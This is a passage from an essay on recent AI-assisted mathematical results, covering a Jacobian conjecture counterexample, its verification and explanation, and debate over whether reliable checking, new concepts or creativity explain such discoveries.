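- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse because it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the third output coordinate is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Adding extra coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

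Two days later, Terence Tao (2026) posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* on his blog, What's new. He noted that the two-dimensional case was still open and explained why a brute-force search was unlikely to find such a map. The polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could contain terms up to degree 18, and all of them except the constant term have to cancel. Tao counts 1,299 conditions against the 120 adjustable coefficients in a general polynomial of degree seven. His formula actually gives 1,329 conditions, and the map's three polynomials have 360 coefficients in total, but the conditions still far outnumber the coefficients. No coefficient in the counterexample is larger than 12, but a program that tried only whole numbers from −12 to 12 would still have about 10^503 maps to check.

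The count is an argument only against blind search. Many ordinary reversible maps, such as the one that sends (x, y, z) to (x + y², y, z), meet all the conditions, so a search among maps with the right structure would have much better odds.

Mathematicians soon found such a structure in the counterexample. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and most cubics can be factored this way in three ways. In (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), for example, any of the three factors can be the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic. So multiplication sends three pairs to the same cubic. But if the two polynomials in a pair have no root in common, a small change to the cubic keeps their roots separate, so the map is reversible nearby. With some scaling and a well-chosen three-dimensional slice, this map becomes the counterexample. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory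 geometric explanation of why that slice is ordinary three-dimensional space.

### What nobody has published about the second result

Again, a person chose the problem. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting it. The published record doesn't show how many attempts Alpöge made, what he asked the model or how much he steered it, and he did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment. He may have contributed substantially, since he has spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind.

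The model's reasoning is not public, so there is no way to tell whether it followed up something unexpected. Online commenters have tried to reconstruct how it found the map. j2kun passed on a suggestion that the map grew out of an older example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, but the evidence was another conversation with Claude. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit had one copy of Fable write hints from the finished answer and a second copy follow them. This may show a possible route to the map, but the copy that wrote the hints already had the answer.

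The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, by contrast, can be checked very reliably. It is a map short enough to fit in a social media post, and a student could verify it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof checker Isabelle to confirm it in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, after others had done so in Lean.

Gao (2026) records in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples the next day and that Speyer published a geometric explanation on 23 July. Gao extended the construction to maps that send arbitrarily many points to the same point, in every dimension above two. He credits himself with the main idea and Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs.

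### What reliable checking makes possible

A likely reason for such leaps in mathematics is that reliable checking makes it practical to try unlikely ideas. If each idea has a 1% chance of working, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will work, and a perfect check will identify it. A check that wrongly accepts 5% of bad ideas would accept about 3 good ideas and 15 bad ones from the same 300, so only one in six accepted ideas would work. With safer ideas that work half the time, about 95% of those the same check accepts would work. A researcher who can't trust the check therefore has a good reason to stay close to what already works.

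Cao and Yang (2026) similarly observe in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that, across the field, AI discovery has moved fastest where results can be verified formally, automatically and with little effort, as in code, mathematics and simulation, because developers can reinforce and select whatever passes. The agents given open research questions had no such verification and discarded ideas after small, weak tests.

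The two results only partly support this explanation. No published account mentions OpenAI's model using a proof checker while it reasoned. People and proof checkers certified the argument afterwards, so during the run the model had to rely on its own judgement of each step. Reliable checking may have helped during training, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe. A direct test would give one model the same budget for a problem with a checkable answer and for an open research question, then compare how far it strays from its first idea on each.

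Several of the nine mathematicians put more weight on patience and breadth of knowledge. Bloom lists four things a human discoverer would have needed: time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, faith in other number systems, and enough specialist theory to complete the disproof. Few people had all four. Wood thinks a group with the nine's expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time the nine spent studying the model's, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. These explanations are compatible with the one about checking, because patience helps little if a searcher can't tell when an idea has worked.

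### New concepts and how to judge them

Cao and Yang think that an AI system's success on checkable problems is weak evidence that it can make open-ended discoveries, because someone has usually supplied the concepts, the form of an acceptable answer and the standard of success before the system begins.

The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing new concepts that remain useful, such as "number" or "entropy", instead of recombining old ones. Cao and Yang give two conditions for a worthwhile concept. It must make solutions shorter overall, including its definition, and it must make some problems solvable that were previously too hard for the available effort. Suppose a concept takes 30 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 50 symbols to 40. It isn't worthwhile for two problems, because it raises the total from 100 symbols to 110, but for ten problems it lowers the total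 from 500 to 430.

Taken literally, the two conditions interfere with each other. Cao and Yang count an unsolvable problem as infinitely long, so a group that contains one has an infinite total length. Any concept that leaves every problem in the group with a solution then passes the first condition, no matter how much length it adds. They presumably mean to count reductions in length only on problems that already had solutions.

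The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of deciding which new concepts to keep. Sometimes the standard is clear but the answer comes slowly, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In the harder case, a concept's value depends on questions nobody can yet ask, so no existing test can measure it. Cao and Yang suggest that groups of AI explorers might need to preserve apparently useless ideas until a use appears. Picbreeder's archive preserved the doughnut in this way.

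By these standards, both mathematical results answer old questions in existing language. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Even so, letting the degree grow might become a reusable technique. Bloom expects number theorists to revisit other problems in geometry, while Sawin found serious obstacles to using the technique on two closely related ones. Nobody can say yet how much it is worth, so the verifier gap exists even in a field with excellent verifiers.

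Cao and Yang claim that no current system would invent the concept of number if it were shown scenes with different quantities of objects but never taught mathematics. This claim is less secure because they report no experiment. They treat DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring pieces of its own solutions into reusable functions, as a limited exception because people supply its tasks and its test of success.

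### Whether the missing creativity is already here

Some of the mathematicians think these results took more than a good search. Shankar writes that the unit distance paper shows models "capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them through. People have also made celebrated discoveries by combining known tools. Litt compares the model's proof with Dvir's solution of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's of the sensitivity conjecture, both short, clever arguments that settled well-known problems. If those count as creative, it is hard to exclude the model's proof just because it used known tools.

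*A Discovery by Accident?*, an essay by vzocca, argues instead that the model produces truths and errors by the same process, can't tell them apart, and depends on people to pick out the truths. The essay is right that a published success doesn't show how many false proofs the model also produced. But it gives no direct evidence that the model couldn't judge its own work, and a success rate of about half on a problem that had been open for 80 years is hard to attribute to luck. Shankar also describes the model finishing methodically, which suggests that it could tell a promising idea from the others, at least in that run.

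Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, proposes measuring the size of a leap by how many bits of hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. He suggests a difficulty of roughly 2^k + t, where k is the number of bits and t is the time the expert then takes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible hint sequences, so ten bits give 1,024 and twenty give about a million. A tireless searcher can try every sequence when k is small, but not when it is large.

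Gowers thinks the unit distance problem would need only a few, fairly general hints. The first is "look for a counterexample", which gives more than one bit of information because almost everyone believed the conjecture. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer list. But he wrote this in May 2026 as speculation, and he also bet that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

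Both AI systems turned to a distant method but kept the goal that people had set. Stanley, by contrast, changed his goal when the alien's face on Picbreeder began to look like a car. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July 2026 that machines were "abysmal" at asking mathematical questions, and that their questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking questions too. Neither OpenAI nor Alpöge has reported asking a model what else its discovery might be good for.
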